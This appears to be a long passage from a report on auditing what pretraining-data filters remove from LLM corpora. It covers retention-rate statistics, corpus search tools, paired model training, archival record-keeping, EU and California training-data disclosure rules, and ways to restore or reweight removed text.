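Auditors can measure a corpus's topics and formats with existing tools such as WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *Organize the Web*. They had large language models label sample pages, then trained small, fast classifiers to imitate the labels. Fan and colleagues ran WebOrganizer on their corpus before and after removing opted-out sites. The shares of news articles and of pages about science and technology fell and the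 share of personal blogs rose, but the overall mixture barely changed.

An audit that uses broad categories can miss a gap. WebOrganizer groups agriculture with manufacturing, mining and utilities, so a filter could discard most writing about poultry farms without visibly changing that category's share of the corpus.

A filter may also select mostly among pages of the same topic and format. Wettig and colleagues tested this by choosing pages at random while matching the mix of topics and formats that a quality filter produces. Models trained on these pages got 84% of the improvement in test scores that the FineWeb-Edu filter brought, but only 35% of the improvement from DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier. A table of topics and formats would therefore probably miss much of what the DCLM classifier does.

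Labels for an author's social group are less reliable, because few pages describe who wrote them. Stranisci and colleagues looked up names in Wikidata, which identifies the people a sentence mentions but not the person who wrote it. Classifiers that infer an author's group from dialect often mislabel web pages.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 posts from hobby forums and 400 of 1,000 pages from farming magazines. The retention rates are 20% and 40%, and their ratio is 0.5. To see how much of this could be chance, the auditor works with the logarithm of the ratio. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of documents, its standard error is approximately

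$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{200}+\frac{0.6}{400}}\approx 0.074.$$

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from $0.5\,e^{-1.96\times0.074}$ to $0.5\,e^{1.96\times0.074}$, or about 0.43 to 0.58. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 documents in each group, the same rates would give a wider interval, from 0.32 to 0.79.

This calculation assumes that the filter's decisions are independent. If the posts come from a handful of forums, one rule about page layout could remove hundreds of them at once, and the real uncertainty would be greater. Stranisci and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured how often filters agreed, because sentences from the same document tend to be alike. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole documents instead of single sentences. An auditor could do the same with whole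 websites.

Comparing many groups also produces false positives. If a filter treated all 576 combinations of WebOrganizer's topics and formats alike, about 29 would still appear to differ at the 95% level. Correcting for multiple tests, as Stranisci and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

**Wrong labels can hide part of a gap or create a false one.** Suppose a filter keeps 20% of hobbyists' posts and 40% of magazine articles, a ratio of 0.5. If 30% of the posts labelled as hobbyists' writing are really magazine articles, the measured rate for hobbyists will be 26% and the ratio 0.65. Now suppose the filter keeps 40% of both, but 30% of the posts labelled as hobbyists' writing are spam, all of which it removes. The measured rate for hobbyists will be 28% and the ratio 0.7 instead of 1. Auditors should therefore check a few hundred labels by hand and estimate how much the errors affect the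 ratio.

Even with perfect labels, a ratio of 0.5 would not prove that the removals were unjustified, because the forums might contain more adverts. It also would not prove that the model had changed. The remaining steps of the audit address both questions.

### Searching for the missing facts

Suppose one of the 800 removed posts says that a keeper's hens caught bird flu from borrowed egg trays. An auditor would have to search trillions of tokens to find out whether the finished corpus still contains this fact.

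Several search tools find phrases with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase such as "borrowed egg trays" next to each other in the list. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses this method to count a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

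A full suffix array takes up several times as much disk space as the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed version that is only 44% of the text's size. Its public search page covers 45.6 terabytes, including the filtered corpus DCLM-Baseline and three raw Common Crawl collections from early 2025, so anyone can compare how often a phrase occurs in each. But DCLM-Baseline comes from crawls made before 2023, so a phrase missing from it may just be newer than those crawls.

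Auditors also need to know how much of a corpus is duplicated. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a toolkit that counts duplicates and sorts documents by website, date and language. They ran it on ten corpora and found that about half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates.

Another tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), starts from a model's answer instead of a removed document. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds, but it requires the model's complete training data.

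An auditor could ask a model about an outbreak and use OLMoTrace to check whether phrases in the answer match keepers' posts or only official reports. But OLMoTrace cannot find documents missing from the corpus, and Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

Searching the training text for word-for-word matches to a model's answers is even less informative about values. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 26,000 answers to moral questions in English and found matches for only about 3.1% of the tokens. The percentage was almost the same for correct and incorrect judgements, so the matches give little idea of where the judgements came from.

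**Exact searches miss reworded text.** *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high each ranked the true source. Each new name interrupted a run of matching words. An exact search would have the same problem if one keeper retold another's story in her own words.

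*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this with a program that searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for changed, added or missing words. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, so words with related meanings count as near matches. On its scale, where an exact match scores 1, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. Because a near match like this can state a different fact, someone still has to read the results.

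The auditor should also record how many independent documents state the fact, because a model may not learn it from only one or two.

### Judging the removals

Auditors can ask readers to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, as Stranisci and colleagues did. Auditors could improve on that study by showing readers the whole page, hiding the filter's decision from them, and recruiting people from the groups concerned.

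In the worked example, suppose readers examine a random 200 of the 800 removed forum posts and would have kept 60 (30%). At that rate, the filter removed about 240 posts worth keeping, with a 95% interval of roughly 190 to 290. Suppose the readers would also have kept 10% of the removed magazine pages. The table counts everything the filter kept as worth keeping.

| Group | Kept by the filter | Removed but worth keeping | Share of worthwhile documents kept |
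|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 200 | 240 | 45% |
| Magazine pages | 400 | 60 | 87% |

The two groups contained almost the same number of worthwhile documents, 440 and 460, so a difference in quality would not justify the gap. If the readers had rejected nearly all the removed posts, the same ratio of 0.5 would mean the forums contained more junk. These judgements depend on who the readers are, so auditors should publish the readers' reasons as well as the totals.

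### Training paired models

Auditors can train two models from scratch, one with the disputed text and one without. Adding the text to a partly trained model, as Fan and colleagues did with medical sites, takes less compute but may exaggerate the text's effect because it comes late in training.

An audit also needs a third model as a control, trained on the same amount of extra text from other sources. The Norwegian experiment lacked one. Auditors should give all three models the same tests, covering facts from the removed documents, prediction of the group's own writing, and any judgements the removals might have affected.

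Auditors should also train each version several times, because scores vary by chance. Training three versions three times each, using models the size of those in Tice and colleagues' study, would take about 180,000 hours of processor time, which would limit most auditors to testing one or two gaps.

Smaller models take less compute to train but can miss the loss of rare facts that a larger model would have learned. Wettig and colleagues used hundreds of models with only 50 million parameters to choose their mixtures of topics and formats. They warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models. Training pairs of models at two or three sizes would at least show whether a gap grows with model size.

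### What outsiders can learn about closed models

When a company keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can still look for indirect evidence, such as archived robots.txt files. These show when a site disallowed AI crawlers, but not whether a company complied, bought a licence or used copies from other sites.

A published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, offers another clue. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects which languages and kinds of text were common in that sample. Wettig and colleagues cite research that used these merge rules to estimate the mixture of a private corpus. Such an estimate might suggest that a corpus contained little Norwegian, but it could not show that a particular forum was missing.

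Outsiders can also quiz the model. Fan and colleagues gave their 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 24.4% correctly, about what it would get by guessing, while the 7-billion-parameter version answered 36.4% correctly. The two probably trained on similar text, so the smallest model's score is poor evidence that the articles were missing from its corpus.

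### When a model's silence is evidence

Historians have long argued about a similar inference, the argument from silence, which concludes that something did not happen, or that a writer did not know of it, because the writer did not mention it. The historian Frances Wood, for example, doubted that Marco Polo had reached China, partly because his book does not mention tea, foot-binding or the Great Wall. Most historians disagree with this reasoning. Such an argument is convincing only if the writer would have known about the thing, meant to give a full account, and thought it important enough to include.

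A model's failure to mention something is evidence of a gap in its corpus under three similar conditions:

- The text would normally have been in a corpus of this kind.
- A model that had trained on the text would have used it in its answer.
- Post-training did not suppress it.

Probability theory can show how strong the evidence is. Let $G$ mean that the text was missing from the corpus, and $S$ that the model did not mention the fact. Then

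$$\frac{P(G\mid S)}{P(\text{not }G\mid S)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(S\mid G)}{P(S\mid\text{not }G)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the odds of a gap before anyone queries the model, and the last is how much the model's silence should change those odds. A model that never saw the text will nearly always omit an arbitrary fact, so $P(S\mid G)$ is close to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often a model that did see the text would omit the fact.

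Suppose a model has learned one keeper's method for disinfecting a coop, but would leave it out of 90% of its answers to a general question about disinfecting coops because there are many other methods. An omission would then raise the odds of a gap by a factor of only 1.1. Asking about the method directly works better. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the best models missed about 30% of Wikipedia facts without reasoning and 12% with it. At those rates, a missed answer would raise the odds of a gap about threefold without reasoning and eightfold with it. The real factors would be smaller for facts from a few forum posts, which are harder to recall than facts from Wikipedia.

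An outsider can check whether the text would normally have been in a corpus by searching for it in Common Crawl or an open corpus. They can check whether a model would have used it by comparing the model's answers about it with its answers about other facts that are equally common in open corpora. If the model correctly answers 80% of questions about those facts but only 10% of questions about facts from one forum, a gap is much more likely.

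Suppression is harder to rule out. If the company has published the base model's weights, an outsider can question the model as it was before post-training. Otherwise they can look for refusals and ask about closely related subjects. A chatbot that describes every protest of a decade except one may have been trained to avoid that protest, or a separate guardrail may be blocking the answer.

A correct answer does not prove that the corpus was complete, because the model might have learned the fact from another page or found it through a web search. Testers should turn off web search before they begin.

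None of these methods can detect people who have never written anything online or appeared in anyone else's pages. A group with no pages has no retention rate, and nobody searching a crawl would expect to find its text. An auditor has to start from a source outside the web, such as a census or a register of poultry farms, and check who is missing from the crawl. If a county has 500 small flocks and the crawl contains posts by only three of their keepers, loosening every filter could restore writing by at most those three.

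## How developers can document and repair what they left out

Outsiders have to guess at the gaps in a corpus mainly because developers rarely publish what their filters removed. Archivists also reject much of the material they receive, but their profession expects them to write down what they rejected and why.

### Archival records and dataset documentation

Archives record their decisions about what to keep in several kinds of document. A disposal schedule lists classes of files, how long an office must keep each one, and what happens to it afterwards. An appraisal report explains why an archivist accepted or rejected a collection. A finding aid, the guide readers use to locate material, mostly describes what the archive holds, but it can also record what was destroyed. ISAD(G), the international standard for describing archives, includes a field for appraisal, destruction and scheduling.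 A historian who finds a gap can check that field before assuming that nobody wrote anything.

Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives in California about how they choose material. Committees set the mission statement and collecting policy. Professional curators then judge whether a collection is rare, authentic and likely to matter to later generations. They go through it folder by folder and discard some items as private or irrelevant. Archivists record these decisions because they expect future readers to need them. In 2020, Jo and Gebru called such layers of review and record-keeping "unheard of" in machine learning.

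The best-known way to document a dataset is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its questions cover why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. The questions about removal include whether the makers cleaned the data, for example by deleting items, and whether they saved the raw version. But a developer can answer both in a sentence without saying how many items it deleted or whose they were.

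Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in the same year. A data statement records why the texts were chosen, what variety of language they use, and some facts about the speakers and the people who labelled the data. It could show that a corpus contains little African American Language, but it would not normally show whether the crawler found little of it or a filter removed most of it.

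A framework that Sasha Luccioni and colleagues published in 2022 comes closer to a disposal record. It recommends that people who withdraw a whole dataset give their reasons, plan for the effects, publish a timetable and allow appeals. It also proposes a central repository to track withdrawals. A notice with these details would have helped researchers who relied on Books3. But the framework applies to datasets already in use, whereas a filter discards pages before anyone outside the company has seen them.

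Developers vary widely in what they publish about their corpora. Desai and colleagues found that most pretraining corpora come with little explanation of how or why their makers selected the text. Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its first Olmo model, is an exception. Its builders described many of their decisions, including using different toxicity filters for different sources, removing phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and deleting documents that overlapped with test questions. They also released their code, and much of the raw material is public, so an outsider with enough computing power can rerun the filters and see what they discard.

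The 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* gives detailed figures for some removals and none for others. For English web text, it lists the tokens left after every step: 100.8 trillion at the start, 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after simple rules and 6.7 trillion after the quality classifier. For scanned documents, the company, Reflection, logged each failure with a reason and measured how often two of its page filters made mistakes. The filter for blank pages, for example, wrongly removed 0.06% of clean pages. The report covers safety filtering in one short paragraph and doesn't give the amounts removed. The logs for scanned documents show that a company can record why it rejected each document even when processing them in bulk.

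### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones must comply by August 2027. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

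The form is mainly an inventory of what went in. Providers list large public datasets, describe their other sources and name the websites that supplied the most crawled text. Three of its questions touch on removal:

- If a provider used only part of a large public dataset, what was its general approach to selecting that part?
- How did it respect opt-outs?
- What measures did it take to avoid or remove illegal content?

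None of these questions requires an amount. The last one excludes selection meant "to increase the capability of the model", so a quality filter would appear only in the answer to the first question, if at all. Providers give the size of the corpus after filtering, and only in bands so broad that 2 billion tokens and 9 trillion fall into the same one. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this choice, since the organisation had proposed precise figures for size and composition. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate their data.

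California's law AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why, but not what they removed or how much. The law does not define "high-level" (Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025) and, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, sets no specific penalty.

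OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published the training data statements California requires by the deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the early statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state instead, and a federal judge refused to block the law, according to AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law*. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) says one aim of the law was to let consumers compare competing systems. Consumers can't do that if every company says it filtered its data for quality and safety.

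Compliance in Europe started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The number rose once enforcement began. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The lab grades summaries from A+ to F. No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta had scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. Both generations of Apertus, whose developers also report how many tokens they lost to opt-outs, scored A+ for usefulness.

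These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, so even a perfect score would not mean that it had disclosed its removals. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. Under illegal content, OpenAI says its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, it ticked "Other", a box the official form does not have, instead of yes or no. It does name one specific source for its exclusions, a US government list of websites notorious for piracy.

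The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) objects to this use of "may", because readers cannot tell whether a company took the step for a particular model. It also found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August. Stricter enforcement should produce fuller lists of sources, but the Commission would have to change the form to get figures on removals.

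### A removal record

Developers can publish more than the law requires. The EU form has an optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". A developer could use it to link to a removal record with one entry per filter. The table shows an entry for a made-up filter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter and version | Graphic-injury classifier 2.3, cut-off 0.8, trained on comments from a video site; runs on English web pages after deduplication |
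| Motive | Safety: to stop the model describing injuries in gory detail |
| Who decided | The data team proposed it; the head of safety and an outside adviser approved it on 3 March 2026 |
| Amount removed | 6 million of 200 million pages (3.0%); 5.4 billion of 150 billion tokens (3.6%) |
| Retention by group | Shops and companies: 99.5% of 100 million pages. News sites: 98% of 40 million. Forums and personal blogs: 93% of 50 million. Health sites and charities: 88% of 10 million |
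| Retention by topic | Animal disease: 71%, from 2,000 labelled pages |
| Known errors | Reviewers would have kept 120 of 400 removed pages, mostly first-aid advice, surgical notes and accounts of sick animals |
| Sample kept | 60,000 removed pages and 60,000 kept pages, chosen at random and stored until 2031 |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if another team reuses the filter |

The filter removes 3% of pages overall but 29% of pages about animal disease, so the poultry keeper's post about her dead flock would be much more likely to be removed than the average page. The reviewers' answers suggest that about 1.8 million of the removed pages were worth keeping, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.1 million.

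A filter's accuracy depends on the pages it judges, so an entry for known errors should identify the pages the developer tested. Reflection tested two public quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages and measured how often each scored a good page above a bad one. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both had nevertheless improved models' test scores in their own projects.

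If developers record why they removed content, people can more easily choose a remedy. A developer can correct a safety classifier that wrongly flags veterinary advice, but needs permission to restore a site that opted out.

A review date is useful because the best cut-off can change as models grow. When Reflection divided English web text into 20 quality tiers, its smallest test models did best on the top three and its largest on the top six. It kept nine tiers for Beam, an even larger model.

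Counts of the pages each filter removed are harder to interpret when filters overlap. If a word list and a quality classifier would both reject a page, it is counted only under whichever runs first. A developer who relaxes the word list may recover few of the pages counted under it, because the classifier still rejects them. Running every filter separately on a sample of the unfiltered pages would show how many pages each one removes that no other filter would.

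Labelling pages by group and topic costs money, and the labels contain errors. But a developer can label only a sample, as in the table, and it already has the information for most of the other fields.

### Objections to keeping records

A developer that filters out material on biological weapons could publish the filter's purpose, its error rate and counts of removed documents by topic, but withhold the list of blocked terms and the saved sample of removed documents. The terms would show people what to search for, and the sample would give them a collection of worrying documents. Archivists similarly list a sealed file in the catalogue, with the reason it is closed and the date it will open, but don't let readers see it until then. The counts by topic would still show harmless losses, such as research on hepatitis.

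Sealing a sample of the removed text works better for personnel files than for papers on making viruses more dangerous. Personnel files become less sensitive as the people in them die, but the papers may be just as dangerous in 50 years, and anyone who steals the sample gets them all at once. For the worst material, a developer might keep the counts and the reviewers' notes but destroy the sample, though nobody could then check the counts.

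Privacy also limits what developers can keep. If a filter removes someone's leaked medical record, keeping a copy for auditors repeats part of the harm. Aggregate counts avoid this as long as the groups are large. A table showing that a filter removed one page by a transgender vet in a named county could identify the author, so statisticians often hide counts below some minimum, such as 10. They usually have to hide a second number too, because if a table gives a total of 1,000 and the visible groups add up to 997, anyone can work out that the hidden count is 3. But this hides the smallest groups, which auditors have the most reason to check. For sexual images of children, a developer should keep only counts and digital fingerprints, with no samples at all.

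A developer's lawyers may object that a record of removals could be used as evidence against the company. If it reports that a filter discarded 2 million pages from a newspaper's website, it also admits to having copied them. It could report only broad categories, such as "news sites", and seal the list of names, but a court could still order it to hand over the list. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews confidential until they died, but after a legal battle it had to give some of the recordings to the police in 2013. A developer that fears lawsuits may decide that it is safer to keep no record, and probably only a legal requirement would change its mind.

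Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding totals. Reflection published token counts for each stage of web filtering without revealing its classifiers. It had less to protect than some rivals, since it also releases its model's weights, but a count of pages by topic reveals little about how to build a filter. The full rules and the samples are more valuable, so a developer could borrow the idea of a supervised reading room for them. Approved researchers would examine the material on the company's computers, and staff would check their notes for secrets before the researchers left.

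Vetted access works only if someone trustworthy does the vetting. A company might turn away its critics, and a government that ordered the removals could also choose the auditors. Even a fair scheme would tend to admit university researchers rather than members of a poultry club, though the club might notice sooner that a subject was missing. Groups like this could instead send questions to the approved researchers, who could search the sample for them.

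Disclosure can also fail because nobody uses it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares current rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A page of retention rates would help auditors, as well as developers deciding whether to reuse a corpus, but it would be of no use to most chatbot users.

### Restoring and reweighting text

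A developer that finds a serious gap can start by restoring what it removed by mistake. Reviewers can't read all 6 million pages that the invented filter discarded, but their judgements can help train a second classifier to check them. Suppose this classifier recovers 80% of the 1.8 million pages worth keeping and mistakenly readmits 5% of the other 4.2 million. It restores 1.44 million good pages and 0.21 million bad ones, so 87% of the restored pages are good. That error rate is acceptable if the bad pages are merely unpleasant, but not if they explain how to make a weapon. For text between these extremes, a developer can mark passages instead of deleting them, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does by adding written reflections to selected documents.

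Restored pages help a finished model only after someone trains it on them. The developer should then test whether the model has learned the missing facts and whether anything else about it has changed.

If the removed pages no longer exist, the developer can give more weight to similar ones that survived. With a retention rate of $r(g)$ for group $g$, the weight that undoes the filter's effect on that group's share is

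$$w(g)=\frac{1}{r(g)}.$$

Since 71% of pages about animal disease were kept, each remaining page would count about 1.4 times. In practice, the model trains on some of them twice.

Developers already use weights like this for other purposes. Beam trained on its code an average of 2.3 times and on its English web text 1.5 times, but on its web text in other languages only 0.7 times. At least 29% of that multilingual text therefore went unused even though it had passed every filter. Reflection could have included it by raising one weight in the mixture and training less on something else.

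Reweighting cannot recover facts that appeared only on the missing pages, and it can reinforce a distortion. The imaginary filter for gruesome text kept 20% of posts about flocks that died and 80% of posts about flocks that recovered, which was half the posts overall. A developer might therefore count each remaining post twice. This restores the number of posts, but only one in five describes a death, compared with half before filtering. Weighting posts about deaths by 5 and posts about recoveries by 1.25 restores the balance. However, the developer would first have to label the posts by outcome, and the model would train on each of the few remaining accounts of dead flocks five times.

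### Licensing and collecting with communities

Developers can negotiate for text that owners have withheld. A licence can restore a newspaper's archive in better condition than a crawler would have collected it, with dates and corrections attached. Licensing helps less with a hobby forum, because the owner might sell access to members' posts without paying the members or asking whether they mind. A developer could make the licence conditional on asking contributors and leaving out the posts of those who decline.

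Small developers could form consortia to share the cost of licences, as libraries do for journal subscriptions. Jo and Gebru cite a count of more than 170 library consortia in 2003. They also report complaints that these consortia are bureaucratic and give richer members more power.

Some gaps remain because nobody ever put the material online. Developers have to fill these gaps by collecting material with the people concerned. Archives have sent equipment to rural areas so that residents could digitise ageing recordings, and Jo and Gebru had seen nothing similar in machine learning. In Britain alone, over a million people reportedly take part in community archives, so a developer could often work with an existing group. Critics of these archives worry that quality falls as more people contribute. A developer could ask experienced members to review new material, but those members may exclude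 neighbours whose accounts they dislike.

Contributors should be able to set conditions on how their material is used. On Mukurtu, the platform for Indigenous communities, people can flag an item as sensitive and specify who may see it, use it or pass it on. Pretraining has no equivalent, because once a model has learned a story, it may repeat it to anyone, and developers can't reliably remove a single document. Developers therefore need to get consent before training, for named models and a fixed period, and should tell contributors that a withdrawal will take effect only in the next model. A community that wants more control could keep its stories in its own database and let a model look them up for people the community has approved.

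Some people will refuse when a developer asks them for material to fill a gap. Suppose a developer asks 100 poultry keepers for their accounts of bird flu, and 40 decline. The developer's removal record should list 40 refusals, without names, so that a later engineer doesn't mistake the missing accounts for an oversight and look for copies. The developer also shouldn't have a model invent posts in the style of the people who refused. If one of the other 60 describes a neighbour who declined, the developer should remove details that identify the neighbour before using the account.
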